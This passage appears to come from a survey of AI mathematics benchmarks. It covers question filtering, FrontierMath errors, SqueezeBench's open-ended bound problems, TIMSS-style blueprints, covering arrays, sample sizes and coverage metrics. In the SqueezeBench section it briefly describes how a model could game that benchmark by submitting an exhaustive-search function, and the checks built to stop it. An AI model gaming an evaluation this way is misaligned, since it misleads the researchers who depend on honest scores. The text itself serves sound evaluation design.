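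While writing, the contributors could see how five leading models answered, and could submit a question only if at most three of the models got it right. The organisers then tested all 100 questions in four stages.

| Date in 2026 | Models | Attempts per question | Solved by the best model | Not yet solved by any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | 10 | 1 | 44 | 41 |
| 22 May | 3 | 20 | 75 | 16 |
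| 2 June | 2 | 3 | 88 | 2 |
| 28 September | 9 | 1 | 91 | 1 |

Most of the drop from 41 unsolved questions to 2 happened within three weeks, so it reflects more attempts and more thinking time rather than a new generation of models. GPT-5.5 solved 44 questions with one attempt at each and 75 at least once in 20 attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 at least once, but only 15% of its attempts were correct. Weaker models given 20 attempts in May had already solved two of the four questions that no model solved in September.

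Web search and code also help. In the September tests, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 questions with a code interpreter and 68 without one, although the effort setting also differed. Stump and colleagues warn that the questions, without answers, have been public since June, and that the papers behind them are steadily entering the web and future training data. Part of the gain may therefore not reflect mathematical ability. They regard the series of dated results, rather than any single score, as their main finding.

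The hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems by the research group Epoch AI, no longer separates the best models either. Manrique, Xia and Szeider report in *SqueezeBench* (2026) that FrontierMath's maintainers consider this tier saturated.

FrontierMath scores from before June 2026 are hard to compare with later ones because many of the original problems contained errors. Stump and colleagues report that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI then corrected 135 of the 350 problems in the four tiers and removed another 12, so 42% of the problems were either corrected or removed. If a third of the problems had been impossible to get right, even a perfect solver would have scored about 67%.

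### A benchmark without a highest score

A set of questions with known answers has a maximum score, and strong models eventually reach it. To avoid this, Manrique and colleagues built SqueezeBench from quantities that nobody knows how to calculate in general. One of its ten problems concerns Golomb rulers, which have n marks placed so that no two pairs are the same distance apart. The shortest ruler with three marks has length 3, with marks at 0, 1 and 3, and the shortest with four has length 6, with marks at 0, 1, 4 and 6. Nobody has a formula for the shortest length f(n), and searching through all possible rulers takes too long as n grows.

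For each problem, the benchmark keeps the best proven lower bound and the best proven upper bound, each written as a function of n. For rulers with 28 marks, the current bounds are 536 and 585. To replace a bound, a model must supply a new function and prove in Lean that

- the function really is a bound on f(n);
- it is at least as good as the old bound for every n;
- it is strictly better for at least one n.

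Each accepted bound becomes the next one to beat, and two independent programs check each proof. Since f itself is a perfect bound, a model could submit a program that computes f by exhaustive search, and no later bound could beat it. To prevent this, the checks evaluate each new function up to n = 100 within a fixed computation budget, and a person looks for functions that start an exhaustive search only above n = 100.

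Manrique and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 5 up to an hour for each of the 20 bounds. The agents made 82 accepted improvements, with at least one to every bound. For one problem, they lowered the upper bound from n(n−1)(n−2)/6 to n(n+3)/18, rounded down. For n = 30, this reduces the bound from 4,060 to 55. Agents based on two newer models then started from the improved bounds, with up to about two hours for each, and improved 19 of the 20 with 60 more submissions.

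None of the first 82 improvements went beyond published results. The starting bounds were deliberately weak, and the agents could search the web. For eight of the ten problems, at least one bound is still weaker than published results for large n. Manrique and colleagues acknowledge that later models may stop making progress, in which case the benchmark would no longer separate them. To compare two models fairly, a researcher has to start both from the same bounds with the same budget and compare their final bounds. Counting accepted submissions would not be a fair comparison, because one large improvement can be worth more than ten small ones.

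### Easy questions that models sometimes miss

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) took the opposite approach in *Humanity's First Exam*, collecting 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

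The researchers built each family from one original question. They required that people could solve it without special knowledge and that a model's failure would look absurd. They also kept the question only if any of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This last test is a much weaker filter than the one in Leipzig. Even if all five models had a 97% chance of success on every attempt, the chance of at least one failure in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%.

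The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family, the average fell to 85.8%. As with UGMathBench, random errors would explain part of the drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The stricter score is still useful to anyone who needs a model to be right every time.

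Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text questions. The benchmark provides little evidence about mathematics itself, because only three of its 136 families test general arithmetic and another eight involve following symbolic rules. MathArena provides some related evidence from Kangaroo 2025, an illustrated contest for middle-school pupils. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 72.3% on it, although people find it far easier than AIME.

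### Choosing questions because models fail them

Apex, the Leipzig questions and Humanity's Last Exam were all filtered to favour questions that models had failed. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam were stricter than those in Leipzig. According to the University of Sydney (2026), they tested every candidate question on leading models and rejected any that an AI answered correctly. Such filters keep a benchmark from being too easy at release, but they also distort its results.

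When a benchmark keeps only questions that a model failed, some of the model's low initial score is due to bad luck, and its score will rise on a second attempt. For example, a model with a 50% chance of solving each of 100 questions will fail about 50. If the builder keeps those, the model's initial score on the new benchmark is zero, but it will solve about half of them on a second attempt. Something similar may have happened in Leipzig. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44, 15 and 13 of the 100 questions in the attempts that decided which to accept, and averaged 52%, 20% and 15% over the 20 later attempts. The test settings may also have differed, but all three scores rose, as this kind of selection would cause.

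Removing the questions that a model solves also raises the share with wrong reference answers, because a model will normally fail those questions. Suppose that 5 of 100 candidate questions have wrong reference answers and a model solves 80% of the other 95. It fails 19 of the 95 and all 5 with wrong answers, so questions with wrong answers rise from 5% of the candidates to 21% of the benchmark. In Leipzig, four answers were corrected after the later tests began, three of them to the answer that GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

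When old and new questions are being compared, the most serious effect of keeping only the questions a model fails is that the new set becomes harder. Suppose writers produce 100 easy and 100 hard new questions, and a model fails 5 of the easy ones and 80 of the hard ones. A benchmark made of the failures is 94% hard questions. If the model then does worse on it than on an old benchmark such as GSM8K, the reason could be that the questions are new or that they are hard. Filtering has discarded nearly all the easy new questions that could have separated these two explanations. Item response theory can't correct this afterwards, because it can't estimate anything from discarded questions.

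GSM1k avoids the problem because Zhang and colleagues chose its questions without looking at what models got wrong. Contests avoid it too, because organisers choose problems with students in mind. On questions like these, the leading models scored almost as well in 2024 as they did on older questions, and they score close to 100% in 2026. But GSM1k copies the style of GSM8K, and AIME changes little from year to year, so their new questions are still fairly familiar.

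BrokenArXiv, another part of MathArena, comes closer to testing unfamiliar questions without selecting the ones models fail. It takes a true statement from the summary of a recent paper, makes it false, and asks a model to prove it. The model passes if it says that the statement is false or that it can't prove it. GPT-5.4 passed only 37.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 only 4.5%, although they correctly answered 67.0% and 58.0% of the ordinary research questions in ArXivMath. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7% of the time. Most benchmarks ask only for proofs of true statements, so models have probably had little practice in refusing. But recognising a false research claim can be hard even for an expert, and these questions aren't easy like GSM1k's.

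## Choosing which combinations to test and checking that they are covered

If a benchmark keeps only the questions that models fail, its mix of difficulty and question types depends on which models its builders tried. Builders can instead decide on the mix first and then collect questions to fit it. People who design school tests have long done this, and software testers have worked out how few combinations a test needs.

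### Purpose and blueprint

The levels each axis needs, and how much each level should count, depend on the purpose of the test. A mathematician choosing a model as a research assistant doesn't need elementary arithmetic questions but may want many proofs with a gap to fill. A school choosing a model as a tutor needs the arithmetic and can leave out graduate exercises. A developer tracking a model's progress needs questions at every difficulty where the model might improve, which is why Sun and colleagues measure the largest gap in a benchmark's difficulties.

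Educational testers record such decisions in a blueprint, a table that sets the share of the test for each kind of question before anyone writes the questions. TIMSS, an international study of fourth- and eighth-grade mathematics and science, has run every four years since 1995. *TIMSS 2027 Assessment Frameworks* (von Davier and Kennedy, 2025) gives the eighth-grade mathematics targets for the next round.

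| Content | Share of points | Thinking required | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 30% | Knowing | 35% |
| Algebra | 30% | Applying | 40% |
| Geometry and measurement | 20% | Reasoning | 25% |
| Data and probability | 20% | | |

Every TIMSS question is assigned to one kind of content and one kind of thinking. The weights reflect what countries teach, so number makes up 50% of the fourth-grade test and algebra has no category of its own. Each grade's test covers 20 topics, each worth about 5%. For the eighth grade, *Content and Cognitive Domains (Grade 8)* therefore gives 15% of the 2023 test to data, which has three topics, and 5% to probability, which has one.

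These targets apply to each axis separately. If content and thinking were unrelated, algebra questions that need reasoning would make up 30% × 25% = 7.5% of the test. But a test with all its reasoning questions in algebra would also meet every target, and nobody could then tell whether a model had trouble with reasoning or with algebra. A benchmark builder who wants to separate two axes therefore needs targets for combinations of levels as well as for each level. Difficulty also needs its own axis, because von Davier and Kennedy report that questions get harder on average from knowing to applying to reasoning.

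The previous TIMSS blueprint also has a comparison level, similar to the ordinary prompts that the GHOSTS scheme lacks. In *TIMSS 2023 Mathematics Framework*, Philpot, Lindquist and colleagues set about 85% of the questions in a problem-solving context and kept at least 15% free of context so that researchers could check whether the amount of reading affects results.

### Listing what is missing

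Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) planned HELM, the general benchmark in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, in the same order. They first described the possible uses of a language model by task, type of text and language. They then chose 16 core scenarios from these, such as answering questions about a passage, and seven kinds of measurement, such as accuracy and robustness to typing errors. They tested 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and measurement. Earlier work had tested the average model on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and HELM raised this to 96.0%.

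Liang and colleagues listed the possible uses before choosing which to test, so they could also say what HELM leaves out, including medical and financial text and all languages other than English. Designers of a mathematics benchmark can do the same by publishing their grid with the empty cells marked.

For practical reasons, HELM aims to cover tasks, types of text and languages separately rather than in every combination. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that this could hide important interactions. For example, a model might detect abusive language well in general but badly in text written by members of a marginalised group. GHOSTS makes the same compromise by trying to include each level somewhere in the benchmark.

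### Every combination or every pair

A full factorial design includes every combination of levels. The three GHOSTS axes give 60 cells, or 80 with ordinary prompts, and adding the seven MATH subjects as a fourth axis would raise the 80 to 560.

A full factorial design has the advantage that it can measure every interaction, where the effect of one axis depends on the level of another. In the invented example near the start, model A scored 40 points lower on easy proofs than on easy final-answer questions, but scored the same on hard questions of both types. This is a two-way interaction between difficulty and question type. If the pattern differed for questions in spoken style, there would also be a three-way interaction.

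Software testers face the same growth in combinations, because a program may have dozens of settings. Their usual solution, described in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026), is to test every combination of a few settings at a time. The t-way coverage of a set of tests is the fraction of possible combinations of t levels, each from a different axis, that appear in the set. A set with full t-way coverage is called a covering array of strength t.

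Their example is a program that runs on three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. One rule excludes two of them. Nine tests are enough to include every pair of levels, for instance Linux with Firefox, or Firefox with the Oracle database. At least nine are needed, because the operating systems and browsers form nine pairs and each test contains only one of these. In general, a covering array of strength 2 needs at least as many tests as there are pairs of levels from its two longest axes, unless some of those pairs are impossible.

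Qin and colleagues cite studies of fault reports in which testing all pairs of settings would have detected over 70% of software faults, and testing all triples about 90%. These percentages may not apply to language models, because a faulty program typically fails whenever certain settings are combined, whereas a model may solve 60% of the questions for one combination and 45% for another.

### Twenty cells for three axes

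Difficulty, with 4 levels, and question type, with 5, are the axes with the most levels in the GHOSTS scheme. They form 20 pairs, so a plan needs at least 20 cells to include every pair of levels from different axes. Twenty cells are enough if the OOD code for each pair is chosen by numbering the difficulty levels from 0 to 3 and the question types from 0 to 4, adding the pair's two numbers, and dividing by 3. The remainder gives the code, with 0 for an unusual encoding (D1), 1 for a terse published solution (D2) and 2 for spoken style (D3).

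| | Q1 Facts | Q2 Overview | Q3 Computation | Q4 Proofs and puzzles | Q5 Completing a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 Arithmetic | D1 | D2 | D3 | D1 | D2 |
| M2 Symbolic | D2 | D3 | D1 | D2 | D3 |
| M3 University | D3 | D1 | D2 | D3 | D1 |
| M4 Olympiad | D1 | D2 | D3 | D1 | D2 |

A reader can check the plan by looking for all three OOD codes in every row and every column. They all appear, so every difficulty level and every question type is paired with every code. The plan therefore contains all 20 + 12 + 15 = 47 pairs while filling a third of the 60 cells. GHOSTS contains at most 19 of these pairs.

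Dividing by 4 instead of 3 makes room for ordinary prompts, which take the remainder 3.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | D1 | D2 | D3 | Ordinary | D1 |
| M2 | D2 | D3 | Ordinary | D1 | D2 |
| M3 | D3 | Ordinary | D1 | D2 | D3 |
| M4 | Ordinary | D1 | D2 | D3 | Ordinary |

This plan still has 20 cells, now out of 80, and contains all 56 pairs.

Twenty cells would be enough even if each OOD code became a separate yes-or-no mark, which allows 160 combinations. The remainder 0 could mean a question with none of the three marks, 1 could mean D1 with D3, 2 could mean D2 with D3, and 3 could mean D1 with D2. But no question would then have exactly one mark, so it would be unclear whether a low score on questions that are both spoken and unusually encoded came from one property, the other, or the two together.

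### What the short plan can't separate

In the plan with ordinary prompts, averaging the scores for each OOD level can be misleading because the levels contain different mixes of difficulty. Two of the five ordinary cells are at olympiad level, while two of the five D1 cells are at arithmetic level. Suppose a model scores 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% on the four difficulty levels, and nothing else affects its scores. It would average 66% on D1 and 54% on ordinary prompts, so the unusual encoding would appear to help by 12 points.

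Q1 and Q5 have the same codes in every row, so giving each of them half weight corrects the imbalance and makes all four averages 60%. A regression that estimates a separate effect for each level would also work.

No weighting can correct for interactions between factors. The plan tests each pair of difficulty and question type at only one OOD level. For example, olympiad proofs appear only in spoken style. If a model does 24 points worse on olympiad proofs than its results on olympiad problems and on proofs would suggest, its weighted average for spoken style will fall by 24/4 = 6 points, even if spoken style has no effect. The plan also can't estimate three-way interactions, because that would require testing the same pair of difficulty and question type at several OOD levels.

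A plan with 40 cells avoids much of this confusion. It uses the first table for the three OOD codes and adds an ordinary cell to each of the 20 pairs. A researcher can then compare spoken olympiad-level computations with ordinary olympiad-level computations, and each OOD code has six or seven such comparisons. The plan still wouldn't show how spoken style affects olympiad proofs, because that cell would remain empty, but researchers could no longer mistake any special difficulty of olympiad proofs for an effect of style.

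For D1 and D3, the builder can often make the second version by rewriting an ordinary question, which gives the advantages of a paired design. D2 needs separate problems, because rewording a problem can't shorten its published solution.

### Cells that make no sense

Some combinations in the tables are hard to fill. A request for a definition (Q1) or an overview (Q2) has no solution in the usual sense, so it can hardly have a terse published solution (D2). Software testers call a rule that excludes such combinations a constraint, and they count only the valid combinations. Anyone calculating coverage should likewise leave impossible cells out of the total and list them separately from cells that are possible but empty.

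Constraints can make a plan longer even though they reduce the number of combinations. If D2 questions can't come from Q1 or Q2, they have to come from Q3, Q4 and Q5. Each of those columns has four cells and must contain all four OOD levels, so it can include D2 only once. That gives three D2 cells, but D2 has to appear at all four difficulty levels, so 20 cells are no longer enough.

Twenty-one do. The builder can change the two impossible D2 cells in the second table to ordinary prompts and add one cell for completing a proof in elementary arithmetic with a terse published solution.

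Other cells are possible but would contain questions that few people would ever ask, such as the M1 overview question "Which are the most important theorems of elementary arithmetic?" Unless the purpose of the test gives a reason to include such questions, dropping the cell is better than filling it with artificial ones, because we could learn little about real use from any effect measured there.

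### How many questions each cell needs

Suppose a model would solve a share p of all the questions that could go in a cell, and the benchmark contains n of them chosen at random. The usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The margin is widest when p is 50%. To keep it within 5 percentage points in that case, n must be at least 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 384.2, so each cell needs 385 questions. Sixty cells would need 23,100 questions, and 80 cells would need 30,800.

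The 20-cell plans need far fewer questions, because that margin has to hold only for each level, not for each cell. With 97 questions in every cell, the total is 1,940. Each question type has four cells and 388 questions, and each difficulty level has five cells and 485 questions. The OOD levels have between 485 and 679 questions, and the margins for Q1 and Q5 stay below 5 points even with their half weights. A single cell has a margin of about 10 points.

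The 40-cell plan needs only slightly more questions, with 49 per cell and 1,960 in total. The margins of error for the three OOD codes are at most 5.7 points. If many questions are rewritten versions of others, the margins for difficulty and question type are wider because the results are not independent.

Larger families of variants make this worse. If the questions come in groups of four whose results have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 1/(1 + 3 × 0.5), or 40%, of the nominal size. A difficulty level with 485 such questions would be as informative as one with 194 independent questions, and its margin of error would be 7 points.

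Comparing two levels also takes more questions than measuring one. The margin of error for the difference between two question types with 388 questions each is about 7 points, so the plan could miss a real difference of 5 points.

Grading is the main expense for proofs. Experts in the study by Gonzalez and colleagues spent an average of at least 44 minutes on each one. At that rate, grading the 388 proofs and puzzles in a 20-cell plan would take about 285 hours for every model tested. A design with 60 cells of 385 questions each has 4,620 proofs and puzzles, which would take about 3,400 hours per model. Elementary proofs would take less time, but experts might also have to read the answers to overview questions.

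A builder can save time by accepting a wider margin of error where grading is slow. With 25 questions in each of the four proof cells, grading takes about 73 hours per model and the margin of error for proofs is about 10 percentage points. The builder can also have a language model grade all 388 proofs and experts grade a random 100 of them. If the language model passes 80% of all the proofs, and its pass rate on those 100 is 12 percentage points higher than the experts', the corrected estimate is 80 − 12 = 68%.

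### A balanced sample of MATH

A full factorial design is practical when the grid is small and a program can mark the answers. *Token-by-Token Regeneration and Domain Biases* (Evstafev, 2025) used 27 problems from MATH for each combination of seven subjects and five difficulty levels, 945 in all. Ten mostly small models wrote Python programs to compute the answers, with up to ten attempts per problem, and a larger model judged the output. GPT-4o mini did best with 83.7%, and the weakest model scored 49.2%. Accuracy fell by 10 to 32 points between level 1 and level 5, depending on the model.

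The models did best on algebra and worst on number theory. Every subject in the sample has the same number of problems at each level, so the gap can't be due to number theory having more level 5 problems. But MATH rates difficulty within each subject, so level 5 may still be harder in number theory than in algebra.

The sample is large enough to compute average scores for each difficulty level or each subject, but not for single cells (one subject at one level). In the worst case, the margin of error is 7 points for a difficulty level (189 problems), 8 points for a subject (135) and 19 points for a cell (27). A table of all 35 cells for one model would be mostly noise. The sample also has the same gaps in question type and OOD likelihood as MATH.

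### Checking the finished benchmark

A plan shows only what its authors meant to collect. Six checks can show whether the questions fit it.

1. Two people label every question on all the axes, without seeing the plan or each other's labels. The builder publishes how often they agree, corrected for chance. If they agree on 80% of the difficulty labels, and chance alone would produce 25%, Cohen's kappa is (0.80 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.73. If the labellers often disagree about a level, its definition needs work before anyone interprets the scores.

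2. The builder counts the questions in each cell and publishes the whole table, including the zeros, along with the share of valid pairs that the benchmark contains. A count of one fills a cell on paper but tells us almost nothing about a model, so the table should also mark cells that fall short of their target.

3. For each pair of axes, the builder calculates how strongly they vary together. Cramér's V, a common measure for categories, is 0 if two axes are unrelated and 1 if they are completely tied together. It equals √(χ²/(n(k − 1))), where χ² measures how far the counts are from those expected for unrelated axes, n is the number of questions and k is the number of levels on the shorter axis. The invented benchmark with 40, 10, 10 and 40 questions has a V of 0.6. In the 20-cell plan with ordinary prompts, V is 0.2 for difficulty and OOD level, because of the imbalance described above,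 and 0 for the other two pairs.

4. After a wide range of models has attempted the questions, the builder estimates difficulty from their answers, separately for each question type. Questions with the same label may turn out to be spread over most of the scale, or the levels may come out in a different order. Either result is a reason to revise the labels, but not to delete questions that models found unexpectedly easy or hard, since this would bring back the selection that the plan was meant to avoid.

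5. For every new model, someone checks again which questions are likely to be unfamiliar, using their dates, the truncated-question test and, for open models, a search of the training data. The OOD label should carry the date of the check and the name of the model.

6. The published results give each cell's score with its number of questions and a margin of error. Among 20 cells with 95% intervals, about one interval will miss the true value by chance, so a single surprising cell is weak evidence. The simple formula also fails near 0% and 100%. A model that solves all 27 problems in a cell would get a margin of zero, although its true success rate could be as low as 87%.

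### A questionnaire for mathematics datasets

Readers can repeat these checks only if the builder publishes how the labels were produced. A datasheet is a standard questionnaire that a dataset's creators fill in and publish with the data. For mathematics datasets, Frieder and colleagues proposed adding 16 questions to the general version.

Seven of these apply to every mathematics dataset. Two cover the dataset's focus and whether it includes the steps towards a proof or only finished results. Three cover the level and type of difficulty, who rated it, and on what scale. The type distinguishes abstraction from the complexity of the proofs, much as the first section distinguished abstraction from ingenuity. Another is for codes from the Mathematics Subject Classification, the standard list of fields. The last covers whether any proofs are "motivated" and who confirmed this. A motivated proof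 explains how one might have thought of each step.

Six more are for datasets in ordinary language. They cover which items people checked for correctness, how they checked them, how many people did the checking, how detailed the proofs are, what other labels the dataset has and what language it is in. Three are for formal mathematics and record the proof checker, its version and the libraries the dataset depends on.

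The answers would make some known weaknesses easy to see, such as MATH's separate difficulty scales and GHOSTS's reliance on a single rater.

However, the mathematical questions don't cover distance from the training data or how many items each combination of levels contains. A builder could add when each item was written, where it or its solution has appeared, and a table of the item counts. The dates matter most because nobody can reliably reconstruct them a few years later.

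### Whether coverage finds errors

A benchmark can include every pair of levels and still miss many of a model's failures. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how many are missed, using models that answer questions about pictures. They altered each picture in five ways, such as blurring it, and the wording of each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each alteration had four strengths, which gave (5 × 4) × (5 × 4) = 400 combined versions of each of 1,500 questions. Four models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters answered every version, so Wan and Wang could work out what a test using only some of the versions would have found.

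Two of the models, both from the Qwen family, answered some questions correctly in the original version and in all 40 versions with a single alteration, but failed 26% to 29% of these questions in at least one combined version. Testing each axis separately would not have revealed any of these failures. Average accuracy would not have shown them either, because the models failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined versions.

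The table shows the share of these vulnerable questions that different plans found with 25 combined versions per question.

| Plan | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random versions | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array for all pairs | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest alterations first | 65% | 68% |
| Versions that other models failed most often | 80% | 80% |

It takes at least 25 combinations to include every pair, because there are five kinds of alteration for the picture and five for the wording. Wan and Wang tried 64 covering arrays. These did better than random choice, but even the best found fewer failures than starting with the strongest alterations. They conclude that covering pairs and finding failures are different goals.

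That conclusion probably holds for mathematics too, although the study used small models and no mathematics benchmark. Someone looking for a model's weaknesses should start with the combinations that earlier models failed on, but scores on those combinations would underestimate how well the model does in general. A builder with both aims can keep a balanced set for measuring general performance and a separate set for finding weaknesses.

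An older dispute asks whether coverage has any connection with errors at all. Several research groups had measured which combinations of activity a test set produces inside a neural network. Z. Li, Ma and others objected in 2019 that this coverage did not correlate with the number of errors on natural inputs, and that most of the possible combinations never occur naturally. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, replied that one should compare the test data with the training data instead of with everything possible. For a test set T and a training set S, their measure is

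(number of pairs of levels in T that are missing from S) / (number of pairs of levels in T).

To test it, they trained a network to recognise upright handwritten digits and then showed it rotated ones. They described each image by four properties, including its digit and how dark it was. At the same angle, the network made more errors on images with at least one pair of properties that had not occurred together in training. It recognised 18% of these images at 45 degrees, compared with 49% of the others, and 81% at 15 degrees, compared with 96%.

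The reply is weaker for whole test sets. As the rotation increased from 15 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 95% to 17%, but the share of pairs in the rotated images that were absent from the training data stayed between 5% and 10%. Only the reverse measure, the share of training pairs absent from the rotated images, rose steadily, from 4% to 28%. Even that correlation disappeared when Cody and colleagues left out one of the four properties, an image's position on a map that another network had learned from the upright digits. They also measured coverage of the data, while the critics mainly studied activity inside networks, so the two sides were partly testing different things.

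Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, extended the work to six datasets, on subjects from wine to breast cancer. They compared the combinations in correctly and incorrectly classified items, and tried to widen the difference by first learning new properties that separate the classes better. This helped in 10 of 18 comparisons, had no significant effect in five and made the result worse in three, all three on a dataset of rice grains. Part of the difference they measured may be due to size, because an accurate model makes few errors and a small set of items contains fewer combinations than a large one, regardless of what the items are. The difference grew with accuracy, as would be expected if size had this effect.

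In all these studies, coverage was informative only when it was defined by properties that affected the model's behavior. The axes of a mathematics benchmark must also affect it, and the 40-cell plan can test whether they do. If several models' scores on spoken and ordinary questions differ by at most a few points in every pair where the plan compares them, the builder can drop spoken style from the next version and use those questions to fill other cells.
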